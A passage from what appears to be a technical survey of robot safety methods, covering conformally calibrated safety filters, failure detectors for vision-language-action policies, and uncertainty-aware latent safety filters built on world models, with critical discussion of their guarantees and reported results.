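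### Adaptive thresholds in safety filters

A safety filter lets a task policy act until a learned value function rates its next action as unsafe, then hands control to a backup policy. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) makes the switching threshold adaptive. After each action, its method, ACoFi, recalculates the action's value from the next observation and records how much too optimistic the original estimate was. Adaptive conformal inference then sets a quantile of these past scores, which raises the threshold that the next action has to reach. After many errors, the threshold becomes infinite and the backup policy takes over.

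In a simulated driving task with obstacles, the task policy alone entered states that the value function rated as unsafe in 287 of 1,000 steps. A filter with a fixed threshold reduced this to 140, and ACoFi reduced it to between 20 and 54, depending on the target error rate. Both filters also reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and between 0.8 and 1.3 with ACoFi.

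Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, task actions lead to a value below the safety margin in at most a fraction α of all steps. They also apply this limit to the steps under the task policy alone, but that does not follow from the proof. With α = 0.2, the backup policy was in control for 424 of the 1,000 steps. If all 200 permitted errors fell in the remaining 576 steps, the error rate under the task policy would be 35%.

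Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, connect prediction errors to actual safety violations. Their controller accepts an action only if the action's predicted safety margin is at least as large as the current threshold on the prediction error. An accepted action can then violate the safety limit only if the error exceeds the threshold, so every violation counts as a miss. This requires that an acceptable action, such as emergency braking, always exist.

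The correction also depends on severity. A miss normally counts as 1, but a miss with a violation counts as 1 + βc, where c is the damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The long-run violation rate is then at most α and the average damage at most α/β. With β = 9, the worst violation uses as much of the error allowance as ten ordinary misses.

In simulation, weighting errors by severity reduced both violations and damage compared with standard adaptive conformal inference at the same α. On a task in which a car has to climb a hill, violations fell from 5.98% to 1.53% of steps at α = 0.1. However, lowering the target was more effective on this task than weighting errors by severity. The standard method with α = 0.01 had violations in 0.89% of steps, and it also had less damage and a better task score than the new method with α = 0.1.

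### Whether feedback comes before harm

Feedback is easiest to get when the robot predicts something it can soon measure. Huang and colleagues' car can check its predicted distance three steps later, and a wrong prediction is usually harmless if there is still room to brake. Wu and colleagues' controller measures its safety margin after every step. Both can correct the threshold before an accident if prediction errors grow gradually and the sensors are accurate.

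ACoFi also receives feedback after every step, but that feedback comes from the value function ACoFi is supposed to check. Huriot and colleagues point out that the filter never observes whether the robot is actually safe. If the value function consistently rates a metal bowl in a running microwave as safe, its successive estimates agree, so the score stays at zero and the threshold does not rise.

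A person can give feedback before the robot acts, if the robot pauses to ask. But a planner that asks only when several options remain gets no label when it confidently chooses a single wrong one. It therefore needs occasional checks at steps where it would not have asked, and these cannot be too rare. With one check per 100 steps, γ = 0.05 and scores between 0 and 1, one observed miss raises the threshold by 4.5, and the robot would then treat every action as possible for hundreds of steps.

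If the only feedback is the damage itself, updating cannot prevent the first accident. At α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the sets can miss three times in a row before they contain every action. A step size above 0.11 reduces this to one miss but makes the sets less stable. Starting with α₁ = 0 makes the sets large at first, and they shrink only as evidence accumulates. This lowers the limit on excess errors after 100 steps from 0.03 to 0.01, but a miss can still occur once the sets have shrunk.

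## Failure detectors calibrated on successful rollouts

A failure detector is meant to stop a robot before its first accident, which the robot cannot learn to avoid if damage is its only feedback. The detector runs alongside the policy, calculates a score at every step, and raises an alarm when the score leaves the range seen in successful rollouts. Engineers need only successful rollouts to set the threshold, which helps when failures are rare or too dangerous to provoke.

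### A fixed threshold and a band

The simplest detector uses one threshold for the whole run. The engineer records the highest score in each of n successful rollouts and uses the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest of these maxima as the threshold. Here δ is the false-alarm rate she accepts, whereas in earlier sections it was the chance of an unlucky calibration set. A new successful rollout from the same distribution raises an alarm if its own maximum exceeds the threshold, which happens with probability at most δ. As with KnowNo's worst-step score, each rollout counts as one data point.

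A fixed threshold ignores the normal course of a task. Suppose a robot arm's score is usually about 1 as it approaches an object and about 3 as it grasps it. The threshold then has to lie above 3, so a score of 2 during the approach goes unnoticed even though it is twice the usual value. Functional conformal prediction, which Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini developed for data in the form of curves, lets the threshold vary with time:

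1. Split the successful rollouts into two groups.
2. For each step t, compute the mean score μ_t and the typical spread s_t in the first group.
3. For each rollout in the second group, find the largest value of (score − μ_t)/s_t at any step.
4. Take the usual order statistic q of these values, and raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds μ_t + q·s_t.

If q is 2.5 and the spread is 0.2 during the approach and 0.5 during the grasp, the thresholds are 1.5 and 4.25, and the score of 2 now triggers an alarm during the approach. Dietterich and Hostetler build their trajectory intervals in much the same way. The drawback is that only the second group of rollouts determines q. With ten successful rollouts, a fixed threshold exists if δ is at least 1/11, or about 9%, but a band that splits them into two groups of five needs a δ of at least 1/6, or about 17%.

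If an engineer used the simpler method of taking the 95th percentile of the successful scores separately at each step, false alarms could add up over a run, just as misses do with prediction sets calibrated step by step.

### False alarms and missed failures

The guarantee covers only successful rollouts from the base distribution. Suppose a robot performs 1,000 rollouts from this distribution, 800 of them succeed, and δ is 0.05. The engineer should expect at most 40 false alarms. But because the threshold was set using only successful rollouts, the detector may miss any number of the 200 failures, and it would still satisfy the guarantee if it never raised an alarm.

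This makes both an alarm and the absence of one hard to interpret. If the detector catches every failure, there are up to 240 alarms, and at least five out of six are correct. If it catches none, every alarm is false. In the worst case, 200 of the 960 rollouts without an alarm fail, a rate of 20.8%, which is slightly higher than the 20% failure rate among all rollouts.

The limit of 40 is also an average over calibration sets. With 99 successful calibration rollouts, the expected number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 17 across sets, so an engineer who calibrates once could easily end up with 57 instead of 40.

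### What the detectors measure

The false-alarm bound holds for any score, but the number of failures a detector catches depends on how well its score separates failures from successes. FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues introduced in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), detects unfamiliar observations. Its main score comes from a flow-matching model, a network that learns to turn random noise into the image features the policy computes in successful runs. Running this model backwards turns the features of a new observation into a noise vector. The score is the squared length of that vector, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

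SAFE, by Gu and colleagues (2025), monitors VLA models such as OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST. At each step, a small network uses the model's internal features to estimate whether the rollout will fail. Gu and colleagues train this network on successful and failed rollouts, then test it on tasks outside its training data. However, SAFE sets its time-varying band using only successful rollouts, so its guarantee does not limit missed failures either.

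*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) presents FIPER, a detector that combines the novelty of observations with the uncertainty of actions. FIPER measures novelty with two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on observations from successful rollouts. Their outputs are similar on familiar observations and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones.

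To measure uncertainty, FIPER has the policy generate many action sequences from the same observation. It divides the range of each action component into bins and calculates the entropy of the samples, which is high when they spread over many bins. Variance would be a poor substitute because it is also large when half of the sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, even though both routes are fine. The entropy stays fairly low in that case because the samples fall into a few bins.

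FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. A new tablecloth may make every observation unfamiliar, but it doesn't trigger an alarm if the sampled actions still agree. Uncertainty in a familiar scene doesn't trigger one either, since it may only reflect varied demonstrations. However, FIPER also raises no alarm when the policy consistently chooses the wrong action in an unfamiliar scene.

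The combined rule also has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, because a joint alarm requires a novelty alarm, which has a probability of at most δ in successful rollouts. If either score alone could trigger an alarm, the bound would be 2δ.

### How well FIPER works

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They provoked failures by changing details such as block size or the rope's starting position. They used 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and ten for each real one. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Alarm time is a percentage of the maximum run length.

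| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect's noise score | 69% | 35% |
| FIPER, novelty only | 67% | 18% |
| FIPER, action uncertainty only | 74% | 25% |
| FIPER, both | 78% | 30% |

FIPER's advantage varied by task. It reached 85% on the rope task, compared with 65% for FAIL-Detect's score, but the two were practically equal on block sorting. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on these same tasks, so the figures probably overstate how well all of them perform.

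The 78% figure also comes from a threshold set separately at each step, which has no guarantee. The next table compares this threshold with the two that have guarantees.

| FIPER's threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate at each step | 91% | 35% |
| Band | 72% | 16% |
| Fixed | 59% | 13% |

Römer and colleagues averaged these results over values of δ from 1% to 10%, so both guaranteed thresholds had false alarm rates above δ. This does not contradict the theorem, because the test included successes in changed environments. Römer and colleagues also used the same rollouts to train the novelty network and set the thresholds, which violates the theorem's assumptions. For the real tasks, ten rollouts are too few for any δ below 9%.

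### Unfamiliar situations that end well

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks under unfamiliar conditions, including changes to the camera position, lighting, instruction wording and object layout. Of 1,400 rollouts under these conditions, 751 succeeded. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% with changed layouts to 77.5% with changed camera positions. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag all 1,400 rollouts, and more than half of its alarms would be false.

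VLA-Scope first uses the initial image and instruction to detect whether the situation is unfamiliar and what has changed. If so, a second model predicts failure from the type of change, the actions so far and an average of OpenVLA's internal features. Zhu and colleagues report the second model's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. It rose from 0.69 after ten actions to 0.85 after 60, with rollouts limited to 220 actions. A version of SAFE that they retrained on the same data reached 0.81 after 60 actions.

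VLA-Scope raises an alarm when the estimated risk reaches 0.5, a threshold set without conformal calibration. After 60 actions, 12.5% of the rollouts that eventually succeeded were above this threshold, but 50.7% had reached it at least once by then. An engineer who calibrated on single steps would therefore greatly underestimate how often the detector interrupts a successful run. The first stage also failed to recognise a changed situation in 216 of the 1,400 rollouts; 45 of those rollouts failed and would have received no risk score.

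Farid, Veer and Majumdar had already linked distribution shift to performance in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021). They trained policies with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits how much worse a learned policy can do on new environments than on those in its training sample. If the robot does clearly worse than the bound allows, the environments have probably changed. Suppose the bound limits failures to 10% and the robot fails in five of its first ten runs. Without a shift, the probability of five or more failures would be at most 0.16%. Such a detector ignores harmless changes, but it can't prevent the first failures because it uses them as evidence.

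### New tasks and changed surroundings

Calibration on familiar rollouts gives no guarantee for new tasks, objects or instructions, where failures may be more common. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds changed situations to SAFE's training and calibration data by placing distracting objects in the scene or rewording the instruction without changing the task, then running the policy again. It evaluates the detector with the F1 score, which is high only if the detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are justified. The table gives average scores over values of δ from 0.1 to 0.9, along with the score of a rule that flags every rollout.

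| Setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Flag every rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π₀ | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Real robot, π₀ | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Real robot, π₀-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings, but with π₀ on the real robot, flagging every rollout gave a higher F1 score than either detector. F1 favours frequent alarms when most rollouts fail, so it is a poor measure of whether a detector would be useful in practice.

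Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore exchangeability under arbitrary shifts. The false-alarm bound would hold if deployment had the same mix of familiar and changed situations as the calibration data, but only on average over that mix. If half of the successful rollouts come from changed situations, a 5% limit allows a false-alarm rate of 10% in those situations and 0% in familiar ones.

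*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) attributes some of SAFE's errors to its training labels, which mark every step of a failed rollout as a failure, even the normal approach before a missed grasp. FailureSpot first learns from automatic warning signs, such as successive action sequences that contradict each other or unusually small or large movements. People then mark the failing steps in up to 15% of the rollouts from the training tasks, chosen because the detector is least certain about them.

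Ma and colleagues used three tasks from the simulated benchmark LIBERO-10 for training and calibration and the other seven for testing. The table gives the AUROC for whole rollouts of the seven test tasks as a percentage, with guessing at 50%.

| Policy | SAFE | FAIL-Detect | FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 67.7 | 67.3 | 81.8 |
| π₀-FAST | 69.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 |
| OpenVLA | 54.5 | 54.8 | 50.3 |

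All three detectors did little better than guessing with OpenVLA. Ma and colleagues suggest that FailureSpot lacked one of its warning signs because OpenVLA outputs one action at a time and successive predictions don't overlap. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it cannot show whether a band calibrated on three tasks keeps its false-alarm rate on seven others.

Their step-by-step labels also show that the term "false alarm" is ambiguous. In some successful rollouts, the robot goes wrong for a while and then recovers. An alarm during that time is correct for the step, but it counts as false under the conformal guarantee because the rollout succeeds. If the calibration set contains such rollouts, their high scores can raise the threshold and make the detector slower to react to similar mistakes.

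### Calibrating on failures

To limit missed failures, the engineer needs calibration data that includes failures. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Aaron Feldman and four colleagues have a person watch rollouts and stop each one when it becomes unsafe, and they record its last state as an error state. They then mark the region of all states within a distance r of a recorded error state. On average over the recorded data, this region contains at least a fraction 1−ε of the error states that future rollouts of the same policy would reach.

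The calculation uses full conformal prediction, which needs no separate calibration set. For a symmetric distance, it only requires measuring how far each of the N error states is from its nearest neighbour among the others. The radius r is the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest of these distances. With 19 error states and ε = 0.1, r is the 18th smallest. A new error state can lie outside the region only if it is one of the two most isolated of the 20 states, which has a probability of at most 10%.

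Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one limits missed failures rather than false alarms. In the example of 1,000 rollouts, with ε = 0.05, the engineer should expect the detector to miss at most ten of the 200 failures, but it may flag any number of the 800 successes. If the recorded errors are far apart, the region can cover most of the states that the robot normally visits. The alarm may also come only when the person would have stopped the robot, so Feldman and colleagues suggest marking a state several steps earlier. They used the method to warn that a quadcopter steering by camera was about to miss a gate.

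Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, limit both false alarms and missed failures. They count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the moment the mistake becomes apparent. Their detector, VLA-TuG, uses a VLA model's internal features. In failed rollouts, it trains only on the steps up to that moment. Like RCIP, they use *Learn then Test* to test each candidate threshold, here against both limits. If none passes, the method returns no threshold. The test is strict enough that, with 80 successful calibration rollouts, at most six may raise an alarm if the engineer wants to certify a false-alarm limit of 20%.

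Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the calibration in 14 experiments with the VLA model GR00T-N1.7 on 218 simulated tasks. For false-alarm limits between 15% and 50%, they found a valid threshold in seven to ten of the experiments, depending on the limit. In these certified experiments, the limits on false alarms and missed failures always held on new rollouts of familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of the certified experiments and the missed-failure limit in 57–90%. A fixed conformal threshold met the false-alarm limit in 57–71% of experiments on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on unseen ones.

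This comparison favours VLA-TuG because *Learn then Test* adds a safety margin, whereas a conformal threshold from a single calibration set can miss the limit even without a shift. It also favours VLA-TuG by excluding the experiments where *Learn then Test* found no threshold. Neither guarantee applies on unseen tasks, but the margin can offset some of the shift.

VLA-TuG still caught fewer than half of the failures in time on unseen tasks. Averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%, it caught 39% when the task required an entirely new skill, compared with 30% for SAFE. On unseen real-robot tasks, VLA-TuG caught 26% and SAFE caught 25%. These results depend on the accuracy of Gemini, the AI model used to label the start of each failure in the videos.

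When both error rates are bounded, the engineer can also work out how often an alarm is correct. If the detector in the example of 1,000 rollouts catches at least 100 of the 200 failures and raises at most 40 false alarms, at least 71% of its alarms are correct.

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), Farid, Snyder, Ren and Majumdar had already used PAC-Bayes theory to bound both kinds of error, and they compared its guarantees with conformal ones. A PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability for the training sample drawn, whereas the basic conformal guarantee averages over calibration sets. The PAC-Bayes bound also needs no separate calibration data, but it may be loose, and the engineer learns its value only after training. With conformal prediction, the engineer chooses the error rate and can use any existing score.

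### When an alarm changes what the robot does

These guarantees describe rollouts in which the detector's alarms don't affect the robot. If an alarm stops the robot or hands control to someone else, the rollout is the same as an unmonitored one until the first alarm. The false-alarm bound therefore still means that the detector interrupts at most a fraction δ of the rollouts that would have succeeded without it. But the engineer can no longer count false alarms in operation, because she can't observe how an interrupted rollout would have ended. To count them, she has to let the robot continue after some alarms, which may be safe only in a simulator.

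The bound does not cover what happens after the first alarm. If a person moves the gripper, the policy may resume from a state that no calibration rollout contains. In one demonstration by Podolinsky and colleagues, a robot was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a drainer. The alarm paused the policy, a correction moved the gripper towards the right compartment, and the policy completed the task. They presented such corrections as examples and did not measure the success rate.

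An intervention can also do harm. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 rollouts would succeed without it, and that it rescues a quarter of the failures the detector catches but spoils half of the successful rollouts it interrupts. With 40 false alarms, it spoils 20 successes. If the detector catches 160 of the 200 failures, the intervention rescues 40, and successes rise from 800 to 820. If the detector catches only 20, the intervention rescues five, and successes fall to 785, even though the false-alarm guarantee is the same.

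The region of suspected errors allows a stronger statement. Suppose the original policy fails in 20% of rollouts, ε is 0.05, and a backup policy takes over as soon as the robot enters the region. At most 1% of rollouts then fail without entering it. Any other failure happens after the backup has taken over, and the calibration does not bound how often that occurs. Feldman and colleagues tested a similar switch in 30 real quadcopter flights on six navigation tasks and report that it made the original controller safer.

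Retraining a policy to make its failures easier to detect also affects its rollouts. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) retrained OpenVLA to give its actions higher probabilities in successful rollouts than in failed ones. Scoring each action by its least certain component gave an AUROC of 0.45 before retraining and 0.73 afterwards, but the success rate fell from 58% to 55%. The retrained policy may also visit different states, so an engineer would have to recalibrate any threshold. A simple linear detector on the unchanged policy reached an AUROC of 0.64, and the test was too small to show that retraining was better.

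Recalibration is risky if the engineer uses only rollouts that finished without an alarm. With δ = 0.05, the detector removes the 5% of successful rollouts with the highest scores. A new threshold based on the rest would also flag 5% of those. After ten calibrations, the threshold would flag about 40% of the successful rollouts that the policy produces on its own, although the calculated false-alarm rate would be 5% each time. To avoid this, the engineer can set aside some rollouts in which the detector records alarms but does not act on them.

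## Safety filters that treat unfamiliar imagined states as unsafe

A failure detector can stop a robot but doesn't provide an alternative action. A safety filter such as ACoFi switches control to a fallback policy, so it has to evaluate each action before the robot carries it out. If the robot relies on cameras, the filter can use a world model to predict an action's result, but these predictions are least reliable for actions unlike any in the model's training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a filter that treats such actions as failures.

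### Looking ahead in a world model

UNISafe uses Dreamer, a common type of world model. An encoder compresses the camera images and the robot's position readings into a list of numbers called the latent state z. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from z and an action, and it can repeat this for many steps without new images. Researchers call this predicted sequence imagination. A classifier trained on labelled failures gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure such as a collapsed tower.

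The filter also has to recognise states from which failure is unavoidable, such as a car too close to a wall to turn away. Reachability analysis finds them by computing a safety value,

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. V(z) is the lowest margin the robot would reach if it acted as safely as possible from z onwards. The filter allows the task policy's next action if the value after it is above a small limit. Otherwise the fallback policy chooses the action with the highest value. Seo and colleagues train V and the fallback policy by reinforcement learning on imagined runs of up to 20 or 30 steps, so the robot doesn't have to fail during this training.

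### Safe outcomes that the model invents

Seo and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The training images never showed the car entering a forbidden region. When the model predicted what would happen there, the imagined car jumped to a safe place outside it. A filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the region is harmless. In *ICAT*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in world models that generate video, which often understate or omit the severe consequences of hazardous actions.

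The predicted state alone does not reveal the error, because a car in a safe place looks normal. In a test where the training data contained no failures, a filter that flagged improbable latent states identified only 56% of the unsafe states. Flagging improbable combinations of state and action raised this to 87%, and UNISafe reached 95%.

### Measuring a lack of data

UNISafe trains five or ten small networks on the same recorded transitions, each starting from different random weights. Each network predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution over the next latent state. The predictions tend to agree where there is enough data, but nothing in training makes them agree elsewhere, so their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. It should not include randomness that more data would not remove, such as the way a falling block bounces.

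Seo and colleagues separate the two by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predicted distributions from the entropy of their average. Suppose two networks predict block positions 2 cm apart. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 1 cm, this difference, which measures their disagreement, is 0.38. If the standard deviation is 4 cm, it falls to 0.03 because the two distributions nearly coincide.

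Conformal prediction then sets the threshold ε above which a transition counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). For a task based on the game Jenga, Seo and colleagues used 30 held-out trajectories from the same source as the training data. For each trajectory, they found the level that at most 10% of its transitions exceed, then set ε to the 28th smallest of these 30 levels. With probability at least 90%, a new trajectory from the same distribution then has at most 10% of its transitions above ε. On average, up to 19% of familiar transitions may exceed ε, since the remaining 10% of trajectories can have any number of transitions above it.

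Using KnowNo's worst-step score would limit false alarms over the whole trajectory, but Seo and colleagues found that it set the threshold so high that too many unfamiliar transitions passed as familiar. Neither version limits how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses, and the same is true of detectors calibrated only on successful rollouts.

### Unfamiliarity as a kind of failure

UNISafe adds the disagreement u of the latest transition to the latent state and replaces the margin with

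min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. This margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u exceeds ε. The reachability analysis then proceeds as before, so it avoids both known failures and unfamiliar transitions.

Suppose the robot could push a Jenga block sideways. The model predicts that the tower will stay up, with a margin of 0.8, but the networks' disagreement is 1.2. With ε = 0.7 and κ = 1, the new margin is −0.5, so the filter blocks the push. It also blocks earlier actions that would leave the robot with no way to avoid such a transition, so the fallback policy can act while a familiar alternative still exists.

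If the disagreement is above ε even for the fallback action, an extended version of the filter stops the robot and calls for a person. In the Jenga task, this filter kept working when the target block had a different colour, but it stopped the robot when the images differed greatly from the training data.

### Cars, blocks and a Jenga tower

In a second test with the simulated car, the training data consisted of 1,000 expert trajectories that avoided a round obstacle and 50 random ones that might hit it. Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, an earlier filter that accounts only for known failures. LatentSafe classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult but safe starting states, the car stayed safe in 63% of runs with LatentSafe and 82% with UNISafe. Over about 10,000 safe starting states, most of them easier, the two filters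 were nearly equal, at 98% and 97%.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The filters monitored two task policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and one trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations. A run that neither succeeded nor failed before the time limit counted as unfinished.

| Task policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
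|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Imitation | LatentSafe | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Imitation | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

UNISafe greatly reduced failures with both policies. With the imitation policy, however, most of the avoided failures became unfinished runs.

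For the Jenga task, Seo and colleagues trained the model on 720 trajectories of a real robot arm, including 90 failures. They replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. It collapsed again in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. Because every sequence had ended in a collapse, this test doesn't measure how often the filter obstructs safe play.

### What component-level assurance leaves out

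Seo and colleagues call their statistical assurance "component-level" because it applies only to labelling transitions as familiar or unfamiliar. In the block task, they set both calibration error rates to 5%, yet one run in five with the reinforcement-learning policy still failed.

The prediction for a familiar transition can still be wrong, because all the networks may have learned the same error. The safety value is only an approximation, even if the world model is correct. The calibration uses latent states that the encoder computed from real images, but the reachability analysis applies ε to states predicted many steps ahead without images. The filter also changes the robot's behaviour, so filtered runs may not be exchangeable with the recorded ones.

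An engineer could obtain an assurance for the whole system by counting failures in complete filtered runs, much as Liu and colleagues do for their VLA policy. If about 200 of 1,000 independent runs failed, the engineer could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 22%. However, this bound would apply only to the task policy used in those runs, whereas UNISafe is meant to work with any task policy.

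### Imagined runs that return to familiar states

Disagreement can also be low when the imagined run is badly wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Biased Dreams*, using four simulated movement tasks and the same type of latent model as UNISafe. They let the model imagine 50 steps, then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the body positions.

From familiar starting states, the position error grew while disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar ones, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error kept growing. The model also systematically predicted higher rewards than the simulator returned. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which imagined runs drift towards states that are common in the training data. Their evidence for the attractor is qualitative, based on two-dimensional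 projections of the latent states.

UNISafe has some protection against this effect because V keeps the lowest margin of the imagined run. If one transition exceeds ε, a later return to familiar states does not raise the value. But this doesn't help if the error builds up through transitions that all stay below ε, as in the runs from familiar starting states. Berger and colleagues, who did not test a safety filter, suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone can't solve the problem and that the latent model may have to change.

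### Correcting for observed prediction errors

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) gives an example in which disagreement between networks fails to reveal a change in the world. A simulated car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks all learned the old speed, so they continue to agree, and disagreement stays below UNISafe's threshold until the car hits an obstacle. ACoFi, which checks whether successive safety values are consistent, also fails to respond in time because its value function came from the same incorrect world model.

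Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next image. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent distances into a radius around the next prediction. The filter judges the action by the lowest safety value of any state within this radius. In the slippery zone, the distance rose sharply and the fallback policy steered the car away in time.

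A larger radius makes the filter more cautious, but it may include latent states that don't correspond to anything physically possible. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius with a threshold calibrated on whole trajectories. An error can exceed the final radius because either the adaptive value or the cap was too small, so their theorem adds the two error rates and a term that shrinks with the length of the run. With their simulation settings, it guarantees with 95% probability that at most 47% of the errors in a 100-step run exceed the radius. This is a weak limit, and it doesn't bound the number of accidents. The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal note that this may be false if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions.

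Cao and Bansal tested safety filters in a simulated task where a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they delayed the images or changed the model's time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it kept classifying states as unfamiliar. Their own filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi.

Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on 480 replays of recorded runs in which a real arm throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. With images delayed by two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as theirs. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, UNISafe also prevented many failures, because its data included no such movement. Cao and Bansal's filter has to observe errors before it can adapt to them, so it begins each run with the radius at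 its cap.

### When safe and unsafe states look the same

A filter is conservative if it refuses many safe actions. This can happen even when no state is unfamiliar, because the encoder may discard information that matters for safety. If the encoder gives almost the same latent state to a clear path and a blocked one, the filter has to treat both alike. Ensemble disagreement can't separate them either, because it depends only on the latent state and the action.

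In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) group similar latent states and actions into cells to measure how many safe transitions a filter must refuse. If a cell contains nine safe transitions and one unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to block the unsafe one. The overlap is the share of safe transitions that lie in cells with at least one unsafe transition. It is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter must refuse to block every unsafe transition in the data. A filter that distinguishes transitions within a cell may refuse fewer, and the overlap depends on how finely one divides the cells.

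Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal past a movable block. The first was the planner's own encoder, trained without safety labels. The second was the same encoder trained with the labels as an additional objective, and the third was a separate encoder trained only on the labels. They calibrated each encoder's filter on unsafe actions so that the probability of accepting a new unsafe action was at most 2%. This guarantee limits missed hazards, whereas UNISafe's limits false alarms.

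| Encoder used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached | Runs ending in contact with wall or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| Planner's encoder | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Planner's encoder with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 7% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, with far fewer contacts. In these runs, the filter used a different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions. All these results come from a single environment.

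The planner's encoder had discarded the position of the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes in which the same action was safe or unsafe depending only on where the block stood, and the filter with this encoder could not tell the two scenes apart in any pair. It still accepted only 1.8% of all hazards, within the 2% limit, but it accepted 15% of those caused by the block. The limit is an average over all kinds of hazard and applies to one action at a time. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, and the planner's proposals may follow a different distribution.

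### Staying near the data or finishing the task

Unfamiliar states are not always dangerous. In the obstacle test, the car could safely leave the mapped area, but the world model had no data from outside it. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to exempt states outside the mapped area from the OOD penalty during training. A robot with only camera images can't make this exception as easily.

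How a filter measures uncertainty also affects how often a robot finishes its task. In the block task, Seo and colleagues tried a version of their filter that does not separate uncertainty due to a lack of data from uncertainty due to randomness. With the reinforcement-learning policy, it lowered failures from 20% to 18% but raised unfinished runs from 8% to 28%. This is worthwhile only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unfinished run, which would be true of a collision with a person but may not be true of a collapsed toy tower.

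A run may also go unfinished because of the task policy. Cao and Bansal point out that the fallback policy can bring the robot back to a safe state, but the task policy then has to continue from there without having been trained to do so. Smaller corrections might reduce this problem. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, adjust the task policy's action smoothly instead of switching to a fallback policy, and report twice the success rate of earlier switching filters.

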